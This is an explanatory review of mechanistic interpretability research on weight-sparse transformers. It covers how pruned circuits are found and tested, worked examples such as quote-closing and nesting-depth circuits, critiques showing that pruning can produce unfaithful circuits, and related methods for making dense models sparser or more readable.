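Gao and colleagues measured how readable the models were using 20 tasks they wrote, in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the next token is `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

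For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model finely into nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel of a query, key or value, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

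Every node has a switch, and switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. An automatic search sets the switches to minimize

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $\lambda$ is the cost of each. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right answer.

At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When the researchers removed only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model, performance on the task collapsed, so the model needed those nodes.

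Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both, since a wider model has more possible places for each connection. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a model that predicts better isn't necessarily easier to read.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

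The clearest circuit closes strings, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in four steps:

1. The token that opens the string contains a quotation mark. Single and double quotation marks activate different channels of the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, and the "quote type" neuron is positive for double ones and negative for single ones.
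3. A head in a much later layer uses the quote detector as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the token that opened the string.
4. The head uses the quote type as its value and copies it to the last token. A positive value favors a double quotation mark, and a negative value favors a single one.

If $d_j$ is the quote detector at position $j$, $c_j$ is the quote type and $q$ is the constant query, the head's output is

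$$h = \sum_j \text{softmax}_j(q\,d_j)\; c_j$$

If $q\,d_j$ is 6 at the opening token and 0 at 20 other tokens, the opening token gets 95% of the attention. If the quote type is 1 for a double quotation mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for the other tokens, the head outputs 0.95 when the opening mark is double and −0.95 when it is single.

Gao and colleagues' explanation covers every weight in the circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues' explanation of GPT-2's name task stops at whole attention heads, each with nearly 200,000 weights. Gao and colleagues make one simplification, treating the query as constant, which they tested on the whole training distribution. Fixing the query raised the loss by 0.000026, less than a fifth of the increase from setting it to zero.

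The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges in total, only 9 of which belong to this circuit. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

### A mistake predicted from the circuit

In a harder task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The token for an opening bracket activates three channels, and a head in layer 2 combines them into a single bracket signal. This head's query is almost zero, so it attends about equally to every token and writes the average of the bracket signal over the text so far. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 favors two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

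An average is an unreliable way to count. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and its errors tracked the activation of the depth channel. They also made the model mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, so they may count in a similar way.

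These predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because they concern what the whole model does with new inputs. To produce the published diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, Gao and colleagues removed by hand some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition if done carelessly. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

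Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits in this much detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The third circuit, which they could explain only in outline, tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that sets its type, and a later head uses that name to find the token and copy the type. Induction heads use a similar two-stage arrangement.

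### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the chip units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, those units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think models like theirs are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

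Sparse models were also hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. On the more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things. Some nodes, like the depth channel, carry information in how strongly they activate, so describing when they are active doesn't fully explain them.

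Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a pair of translators, called a bridge, before each attention and MLP layer. One translator turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. Training rewards accurate translation and predictions that match the dense model's when one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest.

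Gao and colleagues then edited the quote-type channel in a sparse model and translated the edit into a dense model with four layers. The dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In another test, they edited a channel to represent a line of code as beginning with `while` instead of `return`, and the effect was weaker. They call these results preliminary. The edits show that directions in the dense model's activations affect its predictions, but they don't show that the dense model computes those directions with the same circuit as the sparse model.

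### What pruning can invent

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment with models trained on short English stories. The three tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a simplified version of GPT-2's name task, and to end a sentence with a question mark or a period. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

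The researcher then tested whether the circuits matched what the models do. In a nonsense version of the first task, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Pruning can apparently assemble a circuit for a task that the model was never trained to do.

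Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node took negative values for female names in the pruned circuit but positive values for male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name when choosing "he" or "she", but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that responded to names.

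The most worrying result came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every sentence used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could pick the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender. The full model chose correctly in 81% of those cases, so it can't have been relying on the wrong rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points. In 77 runs the circuit reached the target loss, but many of these circuits got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong.

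Normalization explains part of this. Switching off most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, so normalization magnifies what the remaining nodes contribute to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda found that the same effect explains some self-repair.

When the researcher kept the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one, so normalization can't be the whole problem. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) uses a similar correction for image classifiers, dividing by the larger of the full model's value and the circuit's own.

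A commenter who works on parameter decomposition pointed out a more general weakness, which is that pruning tests a circuit only with all the discarded nodes switched off at once. Because the search also chooses which nodes to discard, it can pick ones whose combined absence happens to produce the right answer. The commenter proposed switching off random subsets of the discarded nodes during the search, or subsets that an adversary picks to do the most damage, similar to VPD's test for unnecessary parts. The adversary needs limits, such as having to use the same subset for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it can exploit random noise to break a correct circuit. The commenter didn't report any tests on weight-sparse models.

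These results don't carry over directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because the researcher set discarded nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. The criticism is about pruning, not sparse training itself, and it doesn't affect the mistake on long lists, because the unpruned model made it.

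### Testing one weight at a time

Researchers can also test readability by studying what a single weight does across all the training text, instead of studying circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for samples of nonzero MLP weights in two sparse and two dense models.

Researchers set one of the transformer's weights to zero and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote as many as 100 short Python functions, each a guess at where the weight matters. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

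To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ says it matters. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight and $L_f$ is the loss with this partial removal, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only where $f$ predicts it doesn't matter, and called the result the inverse. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring it where $f$ applies brings the loss down to 2.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.0008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and $f$ applies to no more than half of all positions.

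| Model | Training text | Weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | Short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design | Short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, puts the share of readable weights at 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, consistent with the looser test. The two models trained on short stories give the fairest comparison because they share a design and a training set. On the stricter test, the sparse one has about six times the dense one's share of readable weights. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the percentages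 by up to 30 points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

Most weights failed even in the best model. Some may have a clear role that a short Python function can't express, since such a function can't easily check, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function received only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function received the previous eight tokens. Another limitation is that the method shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

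A neuron's individual weights can provide more detail than its overall label. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, with separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the replication's sparse model, some weights activate a neuron for verbs of speech on words such as "whispered", while others suppress it on words such as "thought".

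### Making existing models sparser

OpenAI suggested extracting sparse circuits from dense models as one way to avoid the extra compute that sparse training needs, and later work has mostly taken this approach. Draye, Lei and colleagues (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025) left the weights dense and continued training existing models to use as few attention links between token positions as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between components, though each component is still a dense block that needs its own explanation.

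Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, shrinks the circuit for one behavior at a time by removing the least important connections between components, training a small add-on to restore the original model's predictions, and repeating both steps until performance drops too far. Across four behaviors and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from a leading search method that leaves the weights unchanged. For the name task, the reduced circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which had roles that researchers had already documented. The training changes the model, however, so the circuit may not describe how the original worked. In 10 of the 11 cases where Senthil Kumar could test this, the reduced circuit predicted the original model's errors better than an ordinary circuit of the same size did.

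Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each dense matrix with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each intermediate unit then reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They applied this to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B and to all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. After some further training, the GPT-2 version had a loss of 3.44. A GPT-2 they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights needed over 100 times as much text to reach 3.45.

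Yan and colleagues also found that, on two of four tasks, removing the circuit from the GPT-2 trained from scratch barely hurt performance or even improved it. But this model kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on activations, so this result is weak evidence about models that keep 1 in 1,000 weights.

### Building in readable units

Few connections are only one way to design a more readable transformer. In Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, the hidden units compute combinations such as "A and B" or "A and not B", where A and B are values between 0 and 1. A penalty on $v(1-v)$ pushes each value $v$ toward 0 or 1, so that it gives a clear yes or no. The average penalty is

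$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}(v)$$

where $\mu$ is the average value. A useful detector that is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest has no penalty, but neither does a dead unit that is always 0. In practice, the penalty produced dead units, so Oskin added a term that requires every unit to vary.

The resulting model predicted text about as well as a conventional one. By Oskin's measure, 78% of the values in its MLP layers and 50% of those in its attention heads were decisive and depended on the context. But only about half of the MLP values had an output that matched a recognizable category of words.

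### Whether the limit on connections is the cause

When Gao and colleagues restricted the network but kept the next-token loss, the circuits became smaller, so next-token prediction doesn't by itself make circuits as tangled as those in dense networks. Their sparse models had other unusual features, such as a limit on activations, but circuit size still changed when they varied only the number of nonzero weights.

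It may also matter that the limit applies during training. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers, then trained them further to recover accuracy. The circuits contained fewer weights only because the whole model did, and they used slightly more nodes than before. Where circuits in the dense model used 15% of all nodes, those in the pruned models used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. A network that learned with all its connections may keep computing in much the same way after most are removed. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were image models and they kept a far larger share of their weights than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

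In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. They trained a small model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active stay on for each token. A language model described sampled neurons and used the descriptions to predict whether they would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 61% for a dense model with the same loss, and 67% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. The extra neurons alone therefore don't explain the improvement.

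The researchers then trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One dense neuron combined neurons for body parts, time expressions and other unrelated things. This is good evidence that compressing many separate features into fewer neurons can make those neurons polysemantic, as superposition theory predicts. But the dense layer learned only to copy the sparse one, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary dense models become polysemantic in the same way.

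It's also unclear how much a sparse model's circuits reveal about a dense model's. Gao and colleagues hope that both kinds share patterns, and they found that both tend to predict the same tokens poorly. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared dense models with ones that had 75% of their weights set to zero, all trained to predict the next step of simple logic proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap between the circuits was low, sometimes close to chance. It looked much higher when they compared the top ten attention heads, but fell sharply once they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Anyone who finds a circuit in a sparse model therefore still has to check for it in the dense one.
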